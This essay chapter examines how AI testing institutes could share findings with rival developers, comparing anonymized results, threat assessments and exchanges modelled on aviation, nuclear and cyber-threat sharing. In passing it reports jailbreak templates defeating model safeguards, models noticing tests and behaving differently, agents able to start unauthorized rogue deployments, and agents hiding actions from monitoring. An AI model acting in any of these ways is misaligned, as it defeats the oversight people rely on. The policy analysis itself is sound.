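The ratings in this table are rough judgements of how strongly each reason counts against sharing. They apply when an institute tells other developers about a finding in confidence and does not publish it.

| Kind of finding | Trade secrets | Help for attackers | Lost access | Secret intelligence | Competition law | Racing | What testers could share at low cost |
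|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strong before release | Weak | Strong | Strong for hacking and weapons | Strong before release | Strong | A warning to check for a certain ability, without the score or release date |
| Safeguards | Moderate | Strong until fixed | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak | The type of attack, and the details if other models share the weakness |
| Unwanted behaviour | Weak | Weak | Moderate, because of embarrassment | Weak | Weak | Weak | Most of the finding, including the conditions that led to it |
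| Testing | Weak | Weak if the tasks stay private | Weak | Moderate if the benchmark is classified | Weak | Weak | Nearly all of it, apart from the tasks |

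## Anonymized and aggregated findings

Testers can reduce some of these drawbacks by leaving out names or combining results. An anonymized finding is a single result without the name of the model or its developer, such as "one model took over a simulated network after a long run". An aggregated finding is a combined result from several models, such as "the models in this round completed 40% of the attack steps on average".

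Publishing anonymized or aggregated findings makes them available to every developer, and each developer knows that its rivals can read them too. To serve as a common input to developers' decisions, the findings must also be usable and arrive before those decisions, which is harder to achieve.

### AISI's colour names

AISI has tried both formats. In May 2024 it published results for five models from major developers under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* describes how the models did at hacking, chemistry and biology, and working independently on a computer, and how well their safeguards held. The results were roughly three to seven weeks old when they came out, since UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) dates the tests to April and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported the results on 20 May.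 All five models were already in public use, so the post could not warn anyone about an unreleased model.

The safeguard results were the most useful to other developers. AISI asked four of the models harmful questions, some from a public set, HarmBench, and some from a private one. Most models usually refused when AISI asked directly, although Green complied with up to 28% of the private questions. AISI then used simple attacks, such as inserting the question into a prepared template. When AISI made five attempts per question, all four models complied at least once with almost every question.

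After all four models failed, a developer outside the group had good reason to suspect its own model, even without knowing who had built the four. It could run the HarmBench questions on its model and try similar templates, probably within days. It would have had to write the attack itself, because AISI had made a separate attack for each model and described them only in general terms.

Identifying the models only by colour made differences in their results harder for other developers to use. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the computer tasks that take a human expert less than an hour, while Green completed less than 10%. An outside developer could not tell which of them its own model resembled, because it did not know their size, their training or who had made them. Tech.eu pointed out that it was also unclear whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

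UK AISI had given each of the five models' developers detailed findings about its own model, so each could probably recognise its own colour and compare its model with the other four. This is also the most direct public evidence for premise 1 in Britain, at least for 2024.

Outsiders might also have been able to identify some of the models. AISI's hacking tests included 95 public challenges, so anyone could have run those on the leading models and compared the results with the published scores. AISI also called each model by the same colour throughout, so someone who recognised Green by its hacking score would have learned how Green handled harmful questions. AISI could have prevented this by using new names for each test, but then readers could not have checked whether the most capable model was also the easiest to misuse.

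### The Trends Report

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its Frontier AI Trends Report, which combined results from more than 30 systems. AISI wrote that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and it did not label the models or developers. Many of the charts show only the best score that any model had reached by a given date.

AISI began testing in November 2023, so the oldest results were about two years old when the report came out. The newest models had been released in October 2025, about two months before the report. Trends go out of date more slowly than single scores, so a developer could still use them to plan the next year's safeguards. For example, the best models completed less than 5% of AISI's hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. But a developer deciding whether to release a model the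 week the report came out would have learned little about that model.

Developers also could not repeat the most sensitive tests, because AISI withheld the details to prevent misuse. A developer whose product AISI had never tested could not tell whether its safeguards would hold for closer to ten minutes or seven hours.

In one of the report's most useful findings, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving an unnamed model's scaffold (the tools and instructions that let a model work through a task). The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an ordinary one needed. A developer that tests its models with a basic scaffold can conclude that it is probably underestimating them, even without knowing which model AISI tested.

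AISI searched over 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging and found none, but in a few cases a model had detected that it was in a test and acted differently. AISI did not explain what had revealed the test or how the behaviour had changed. Other developers would need those details to look for the same problem, and AISI could probably have published them without naming anyone.

The charts also give clues to each model's identity because they plot models by release date. Only a few leading models come out in any month, so a reader with a list of releases can often guess which one set a new record. AISI could group the dates by half-year in the regular editions it plans, but that would make the pace of progress, the main thing the report measures, harder to see.

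### Guessing the developer

Suppose an institute is testing two unreleased models, developer A's and developer B's. It tells all developers that "an unreleased model" has taken over a simulated network. B knows its own model didn't do this, because the institute would have told B. If B also knows that A is the only other company with a model under test, B can infer that the model is A's. Leaving out the name has protected A from journalists and customers, but not from B, the company most likely to exploit the news.

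Including a third developer in the testing might not do much to hide whose model a finding is about. Suppose developer B thought A's model had a 30% chance of being able to take over a network, and developer C's model a 5% chance. If B then learns that exactly one of the two models did it, B should be about 89% sure that it was A's. Alarming capability findings usually concern whichever company is ahead, and its rivals often know which company that is.

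An average can reveal more than an anonymous description. Suppose an institute reports that the models of two developers, A and B, scored 40% on average on a set of hacking tasks, and B knows that its own model scored 30%. The two scores must add up to 80%, so B can work out that A's model scored 50%, even though the institute never published that result.

More generally, if *n* models have an average score of *m* and B's model scored *x*, then

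average of the other models = (*n* × *m* − *x*) / (*n* − 1)

If the same 40% average covers five models and B again scored 30%, B learns only that the other four average 42.5%. But successive reports can undo this protection. If an institute publishes an average of 40% for five models in March, then adds one model and publishes an average of 43% in April, anyone can calculate that the new model scored 6 × 43 − 5 × 40 = 58%.

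An average can also hide the danger that testers want to warn about. Two models that both score 40% have the same average as a pair that scores 10% and 70%. If a model must score about 60% to be capable of taking over a network, the average doesn't show whether either model in a pair can do it. Publishing the highest score would show this, but it would also reveal how far the leading developer has progressed.

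### Ways to hide more

An institute can make identification harder in several ways, but each takes away something that B could use:

| Method | What it hides | What B loses |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until A releases its model | A's release plans | The warning, if B decides first |
| Report a range | A's exact score | Precision near a danger threshold |
| Combine at least five models | Each developer's share of the result | Time, and any sign that one model stands out |
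| Describe the cause and leave out the score | Most of what the result shows about A's progress | A measure of how serious the problem is |

Reporting a range hides A's score only if the range is wide. If the institute reports that the average for A and B is between 35% and 45%, B, whose own model scored 30%, can calculate that A's model scored between 40% and 60%. That hides a lot from a competitor, but if the threshold for concern is 50%, B also cannot tell whether A's model has crossed it.

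Minimum group sizes have a precedent in American health care. Under guidance from 1996, the antitrust authorities generally did not challenge surveys of providers' prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, and no provider accounted for more than a quarter of it. They withdrew the guidance in 2023. There are enough hospitals for such a rule to work, but an AI institute may never have five comparable unreleased models at once. If it also waited three months to share results, some developers would already have released their next model.

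Describing the cause seems the best of these methods for most findings about testing. If the institute warned that low token limits hide some abilities, B could act on the warning the same day without knowing whose model had prompted it. The institute might also find an older public model that shows the same effect and publish the result under that model's name.

But testers have to know the cause first, and perhaps no public model has the ability yet. B also cannot use the updating formula without a score, so it would not know how much to raise its risk estimate before running its own test. If B is ten days from release and has no staff to run that test, it may need the score.

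### Aviation's near-miss reports

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into Mount Weather in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood an instruction in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* adds that United quickly warned its own crews but that other airlines heard nothing. In this example, United corresponds to developer A and TWA to developer B.

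The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also punishes pilots for mistakes, started a reporting programme in April 1975. According to its *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, the FAA decided that people would report more freely if NASA received the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

A report passes through the system in three steps:

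1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker voluntarily describes a dangerous event to NASA.
2. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the people or companies involved, as NASA (2013) explains.
3. They add the result to a public database. If the hazard needs attention, they also send an alert to the authorities and companies that can fix it.

In exchange, the FAA offers reporters protection from fines and from action against their licences. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the total at more than 2 million reports, and AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, counted 94,302 in 2017. The programme's director, Linda Connell, told the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that ASRS had never revealed a reporter's identity in its first million reports.

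Connell also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight. This is a director's account of her own programme, and nobody can test how the past 50 years would have gone without it. Still, reports that didn't name the airlines involved led to a specific change that every airline had to adopt.

The protection would be harder to copy for AI. A pilot mainly fears punishment, which the FAA can promise to waive, but Developer A mainly fears that B will learn about its product, and a regulator can't remove that risk by waiving a penalty. The British and American institutes also have no fines to waive. An employee who had seen a dangerous test result might be in a position more like the pilot's, but a company with one unreleased model would be much easier to recognise than one flight among thousands.

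### Pooled airline data

Airlines also share data as companies. The FAA and the industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007 to combine flight recordings, staff reports and government data. According to ASIAS, seven airlines joined at first, and more than 220 operators have now joined, including private aviation and helicopter operators. The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) reported that by September 2020 the programme had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said accounted for 99% of air carrier operations.

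The airlines don't share their raw data with one another. DOT OIG (2013) describes how MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, keeps the data confidential and calculates the combined results. A board decides how MITRE may use them. Since 2010 each airline has been able to compare its safety performance with an average that doesn't identify any other airline.

An airline could try the same subtraction as B. But if 41 equally large airlines average 40 on some measure and one of them knows its own figure is 30, it learns only that the other 40 average 40.25. Real airlines differ in size, so a very large one might still stand out, but subtraction reveals far less about any one airline than it does about a developer when there are only two.

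Aviation differs from AI in more than numbers. Many aviation hazards belong to a place or procedure that several airlines use. If pilots keep getting terrain warnings near one airport, the airport matters more than which airlines they fly for. But a finding about an AI model often makes sense only with details about that model. Airlines also repeat the same approaches every day, so a warning that takes months to prepare can still prevent the next accident. A warning about an AI model that takes as long may reach developer B after its only chance to hold back a release.

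ASIAS's analysis of terrain warnings led to three new safety measures in 2009, and in 2014 the programme produced the first such measures that did not follow an accident or incident. In 2022 its analysts helped show that Denver needed a new approach route to keep arriving planes further apart, after a decade of work on the problem. The programme's effect on accidents is less clear. The industry had already reported an 83% fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents by the time ASIAS started, so the programme cannot have caused that fall.

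Sharing can fail even in aviation. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing 67 people. Safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, but the FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The Army took only a limited part in safety reporting systems and had no programme to monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports.

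NTSB (2026) listed a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety problems but did not blame ASIAS by name. For AI, the Army's absence shows the risk of pooling results from only the most willing developers. The FAA's inaction shows that premise 4 can fail even when an agency has the data and the power to act.

### California's incident summaries

California has written anonymized reporting into law. SB 53, a law on frontier AI that the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

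From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The State of California lists the first report as due on that date. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The original incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The law lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention other developers.

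The office's reports will rarely give developers a shared basis for release decisions. The office could review an incident in January and wait until the following January to report it. The law also concerns incidents, most of which must involve injury or other serious harm. It would normally exclude a dangerous ability that testers find in an unreleased model, or a jailbreak that caused no harm.

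The wording leaves the office some choice about how much detail to publish. A bare count of incidents would protect the developers and teach their rivals almost nothing. A description of causes, such as an open internet connection in a test environment, could still help other developers a year later if they had the same fault. CalMatters (2025) expects the report to clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but not which models are responsible. Experts may still be able to guess. If a summary described an attack on a platform for sharing AI models in July 2026, most would think of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

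### Calculations on private data

Software can let several parties compute a combined result without showing one another their data. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work on such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the goal as testing AI systems even when the models, data or test questions must stay confidential. The partners plan to use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets an outsider run an approved calculation on data that stay with their owner.

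This could reassure A that nobody will copy its model or read its test records. But the software protects only the inputs to the calculation, so B could still subtract its own score from the published average.

Differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting published statistics, adds random noise to the output. There must be enough noise to mask a change in any one score from 0% to 100%. Such a change moves an average of two scores by 50 points, an average of five by 20 points, and an average of 41 by about 2.4 points. In the standard version of the method, at a commonly used level of protection (ε = 1), the noise adds an average error of about the same size. An error of 2.4 points could be acceptable for a pool of 41 airlines, but with two developers the error would often be larger than the average score.

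Private calculation would probably help B more if an institute used it to test B's own model. The institute could turn what it learned from A's model into a new test and run it on B's model without revealing the questions or taking the model away. B would then get a result about its own model instead of a disguised one about A's, and neither company would see the other's data. The OpenMined agreement could eventually support this, but so far CAISI has announced only research, and its example is measuring how AI affects workers' productivity.

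## Shared threat assessments and closed exchange among developers

An institute can also keep individual test results to itself and tell developers what it concludes from all of them. In a shared threat assessment, the institute uses many tests and other evidence to judge one danger, then gives that judgement to several developers at once. Unlike an average score, the assessment includes an estimate of how likely the danger is, the institute's confidence in that estimate, and recommendations for developers.

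### From test results to a judgement

Intelligence agencies already write such assessments about other threats, and an AI institute could follow similar steps:

1. It picks a question that matters for developers' next decisions, such as whether the coming models will be able to take over a small company's network.
2. It collects its own test results, developers' reports, incidents, published research and perhaps intelligence about attackers.
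3. Its staff weigh this evidence. If several tests share a flaw, they count for little more than one.
4. The staff estimate a probability and state separately how much confidence they have in it.
5. They add advice on what to check or change.
6. They remove anything that points to a particular model, then send the assessment to every developer concerned on the same day, with a list of recipients.

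Step 4 separates likelihood from confidence, which are easy to confuse. If an institute tested four similar models and three took over a network, a standard formula would put the chance that a fifth could do so at (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 67%, assuming the institute started with no idea how common the ability was. With so few tests, the true proportion could easily be anywhere from 34% to 92%. With 30 successes among 40 models, the estimate would be 74% and the range roughly 62% to 84%. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for probabilities of 55–80%, so the institute could call the ability likely in both cases, but it should have much more confidence in the second estimate.

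### A sample assessment

Suppose an institute had given several developers' models long test runs, including A's, and sent this invented assessment to every company about to release a comparable model:

> Frontier models released in the next three months are likely (55–80%) to be able to take over a small company's network without human help. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. We tested models from more than one developer on two sets of simulated networks, built by different teams. When we limited runs to 5 million tokens, we missed the ability nine times out of ten. No staff defended our networks, so real attacks would succeed less often. Before release, developers should repeat their tests with at least 50 million tokens per attempt, and check whether their filters detect an attack spread over many separate requests. We will revise this judgement in four weeks. We sent this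 assessment to every developer on the attached list today.

Developer B, ten days from release, learns from this that its short test provided very little evidence. If such a test misses the ability nine times out of ten, finding nothing should lower the probability that B's model has the ability only from 67% to about 64%. A longer test that misses the ability one time in five would lower the probability from 67% to about 29% if it also found nothing.

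Ten days is probably enough to run the longer test. If B's model takes over the network, B could limit how long customers can leave it working unattended, release it first to customers it has vetted, or delay the release. B can do all this without knowing whether A's model was one of those tested.

The institute could not have written this assessment if A's model had been the only one to succeed. In that case, it could send B an anonymized finding and risk B guessing whose model it described, or wait until other models caught up, which might be too late for B. A provisional assessment with low confidence might be a reasonable compromise, since running longer tests takes little effort even if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected.

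A shared assessment can be wrong, and then every developer that relies on it will make the same mistake. Developers should therefore keep running their own tests, and the institute should explain its evidence in enough detail for them to challenge its conclusions.

Something close to a shared threat assessment already exists for misbehaving AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents used inside AI companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make such deployments robust against serious security measures, but expected that to change substantially within months.

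Any developer can read this and knows that its rivals can too. But "plausibly" could mean almost any probability, and METR planned its next round only for late 2026. A developer that released a model before then had to guess how much the danger had grown.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also inform one another directly. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to models, and "capabilities of concern". According to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, these capabilities include those related to hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, so they would include A's network takeover. But Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the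 sharing as voluntary, so A can keep the result to itself.

The progress update is the main public record of whether members use the agreement. It reports that they have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. None of these examples is a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copied their models by training on the outputs. Rivals have less reason to tell each other about faults in their own products than to cooperate in stopping outsiders from copying them.

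The test breaches of summer 2026 suggest that the Forum is not yet the main channel for urgent warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all members, but according to the known accounts, the news spread through OpenAI's public announcement and the contractor Irregular. Members may also have exchanged private messages, but Anthropic began its search because of the public announcement.

The Forum's membership is also limited. Meserole (2026), its executive director, named six member companies in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which has a testing agreement with the American government, was not among them, nor was any Chinese developer.

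It is unclear whether government findings enter this exchange. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers voluntarily briefing government agencies on new capabilities or early results from their own tests, and calls for clearer legal protections for sharing. A Forum member could presumably tell the others what government testers found in its model, if its agreement with the testers allows this.

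### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues designed their clearinghouse after talking to 66 experts from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. It would work in five steps:

1. A "finder" discovers a dangerous capability. Finders can be developers, hired evaluators, independent researchers or government testers.
2. The finder tells the model's developer and a coordinator, ideally a government office with legal protection for the reports.
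3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency responsible for that danger.
4. For the most serious capabilities, the coordinator sets up a working group of agencies and other defenders.
5. The agency checks the evidence, and the defenders reduce the danger, for example by repairing vulnerable systems or restricting the model.

Government findings can enter at the first step. O'Brien and colleagues also say defenders will need to check that "peer companies' models do not pose potential harms", and B would want somebody to tell it to do that check.

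However, the scenario about attacks on critical infrastructure leaves B out. The coordinator informs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which alerts the National Security Council. American AI companies get stricter security requirements, but nobody in the scenario tells them what the model can do.

This may be because the scheme is mainly meant to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers hear about a capability or get a model that has it. Every additional recipient could shorten that time. A coordinator would need an explicit duty to inform companies with comparable models, or it might tell them last.

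The coordinator could also receive too many reports to read. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if the definition of a dangerous capability is vague, companies may report everything to avoid liability, or too little because they doubt the legal protections apply. They recommend a common scale for sorting reports by urgency, which NIST or a private body such as the Forum could develop.

### Schemes that reward reporting

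*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell only governments how they train and plan to use their models, but report risks, incidents and safeguards to governments, independent experts and one another. The shared information would include the results of external safety tests, so a developer would probably have to tell other developers what government testers found in its model.

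The line between information for governments only and information that developers should also get is hard to draw. In Kolt and colleagues' biology examples, a test of how well a model designs experiments goes only to governments, while a test of whether it can help make a dangerous pathogen also goes to developers. AISI's tests of laboratory troubleshooting could belong to either group. In the cybersecurity examples, only governments would get a list of known flaws in the software used to build a model, even though another developer might be using the same software.

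Only developers that contribute information would receive any. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments for participating in good faith. Developers could anonymize reports that might damage their reputation, but trusted government recipients would still see the names.

Excluding companies that do not contribute gives them a reason to join, but it is risky if they stay out anyway. In the earlier example of five developers, leaving out just one made a harmful release much more likely. A sensible exception would be to send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve less urgent information for contributors. The proposal also leaves open how soon developers must report, and whether the deadline should depend on the release date or a capability threshold.

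*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, calls on Congress to create a voluntary hub, probably at NIST, for reporting incidents and dangerous capabilities. It would cost $10–25 million a year. As a milder incentive, the hub could give contributors earlier or fuller access to its data if they let it share an anonymous, redacted version of their own report. The public would get less detail. A company outside the scheme would therefore learn something, though perhaps too late or in too little detail to use it.

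The federation has since made two proposals that concern the testers more than the findings. In September 2026 it called for an AI evaluation clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them and assign them to audits, so that developers no longer choose their own. This could make audits more independent, but it would not by itself let one developer learn what auditors found at another.

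The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) recommends that federally funded research centres check the standards behind the government's classified tests. One candidate is a centre run by MITRE, which already keeps airlines' pooled safety data confidential. The paper also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Other developers would then understand the system better, but they still would not learn the test results.

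### The clearinghouse in EO 14409

The American government has ordered a clearinghouse of its own, but for information about software vulnerabilities. The White House gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that volunteer. It is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches.

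The order does not mention findings about AI models here. If A's model discovers a flaw in a hospital's database, the clearinghouse can help repair it but has no stated duty to tell B that models can now find such flaws. B might infer this from a sudden rise in vulnerabilities, but B could not infer which model found them or how long it took.

Some findings, such as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, would fall partly within the clearinghouse's role. If developer B's agent had the same software flaws, the clearinghouse could send B a patch. But the hijacking method exploits a weakness in how the model handles instructions, and the order gives the clearinghouse no clear role in sharing that method.

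### Exchange among national institutes

Institutes can also inform developers indirectly by sharing what they learn with one another. Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Any institute could apply this lesson when it next tested a company's model.

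Findings about unreleased models are harder to exchange because each institute depends on its own agreement with the developer. The British and American institutes tested o1 together, but the White House's request of September 2026 showed that even they cannot be sure of getting access to the same models.

If CAISI tells AISI about A's result, AISI can use the lesson when it tests B's model, without telling B where the lesson came from.

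### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial in March. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

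METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Another company with a similar monitoring system could have used the details in August.

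On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

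Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will check how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce controls its public report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a warning about an internal model could reach that committee without reaching any other developer.

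Critics have focused on access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in depth with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can also approve the evaluators in many cases. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

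The limits on reporting matter as much for other developers. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, and say that evaluators should eventually take serious, unresolved concerns to the government. They list a senior employee, the board and a government body as options for raising a concern, but not another developer with the same problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This protects OpenAI's users, but another developer whose model has the same flaw needs a private warning in the meantime.

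Rules that keep evaluators from taking one developer's secrets to a rival could also keep them from passing on useful lessons. Charnock and colleagues suggest limits on what evaluators take away, and waiting periods before they take certain jobs. If the limits cover general testing methods, METR could learn a method at OpenAI and be unable to use it at Anthropic. An agreement could instead list what evaluators may reuse elsewhere, such as the type of attack they tried, once the company has fixed the weakness they found.

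Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls for each assessment to test specific safety claims and report on them publicly. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion. If Apollo finds that training did create this incentive, other developers can check whether their own training did the same.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, an existing business partner that Anthropic will pay directly. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled.

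The exchanges differ mainly in who hears about a finding and how soon:

| Exchange | Who reports what | Who receives it | How fast | Protection | Do government findings enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members report flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members | No public deadline | Agreement among members | Unclear |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Any finder reports dangerous capabilities | Coordinator, then agencies and companies that can help | Before the public | Legal protection for reports | Yes |
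| Kolt and colleagues | Developers report risks, incidents and safeguards | Governments, experts and contributing developers | Left open | Anonymity and limits on commercial details | Probably, through the tested developer |
| Croxton and colleagues | Anyone reports incidents and hazards | Government; contributors and the public in less detail | Possibly in real time for contributors | Redaction and optional anonymity | Not specifically |
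| EO 14409 clearinghouse | Agencies and volunteers report software flaws | Participants and those who need patches | Not specified | Not specified in the order | Not findings about models |
| National institutes | Institutes report methods and some results | Other institutes | Varies | Agreements with developers | Yes |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Evaluators report on models and safeguards | OpenAI, sometimes its board committee, and the public | After each assessment | Redaction and limits on publication | No |

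### Lessons from nuclear operators

American nuclear plants have exchanged confidential findings since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which another plant's experience might have prevented. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They noticed the problem within about 20 minutes, and the reactor was undamaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made much the same mistake, and about half the reactor's core melted.

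The plants' owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its staff study reports of unusual events and send the important lessons to every operator, with recommendations. Visiting teams later check whether each plant has acted on them. No AI exchange described here checks whether developers act on lessons from another company's model, although premise 4 depends on their doing so.

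The visiting teams also rate each plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's ratings at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer uses them in setting premiums. An executive whose plant gets a bad rating therefore faces embarrassment and higher premiums.

Safety did improve. In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners lost money whenever a reactor stopped.

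The experience of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania suggests that confidential pressure is not enough by itself. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. AISI and CAISI have no regulator behind them that can stop a model's release.

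INPO's reviews can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Outsiders can't easily judge how often the reviews miss such problems, because INPO's reports are confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

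Sharing was easier for nuclear operators because most were regulated monopolies with their own territories when INPO started, so a shared lesson rarely helped a competitor. They also knew that another accident anywhere might turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete much more directly, but a disaster with one company's model could lead to restrictions on every company, which gives them at least some of the same reason to cooperate.

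### Members who take and do not give

Companies that share information about cyber threats are often competitors. In 1998, a presidential directive encouraged American industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and financial firms opened theirs the next year. When a member reports an attack, the centre's staff can remove the member's name before warning the others. Each warning has a colour label that shows how widely recipients may share it.

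Such a warning can arrive quickly and still not prevent harm. On 19 September 2012, the financial centre raised its alert level while attackers were flooding banks' websites with traffic. Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase were among the first targets. Over the following week, the attackers still disrupted the websites of Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and PNC. These banks had been warned but could not add enough capacity in a few days to absorb the traffic. B could have the same problem if it learned about a dangerous capability just before release and needed months to develop better safeguards.

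The centres also have members who read everyone's reports and send none. The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in 2003 why this is likely without further incentives. Suppose an exchange has six developers, and a developer that reports a finding loses 3 while each of the other five gains 1. The report is worth making because the total gain of 5 exceeds the loss of 3. But the developer that makes it gets none of that gain, so it would rather stay silent and read the others' reports.

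If only contributors receive reports, an average member has a reason to contribute, since it gives up 3 in value and gets reports worth 5. But if the leading developer already knows most of what its rivals could tell it, their reports might be worth only 2 to it, and it would rather keep its own finding and go without theirs. The rule could therefore fail to get contributions from the company whose capability findings would help the others most.

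When organisations share threat information, most may receive it without contributing any. The US Department of Homeland Security started Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 to distribute technical signs of cyberattacks. Nextgov reported in 2018 that about 190 companies and other non-federal bodies received the data, but only six sent any. The department's inspector general later found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency, on which the programme had come to depend heavily, had stopped contributing.

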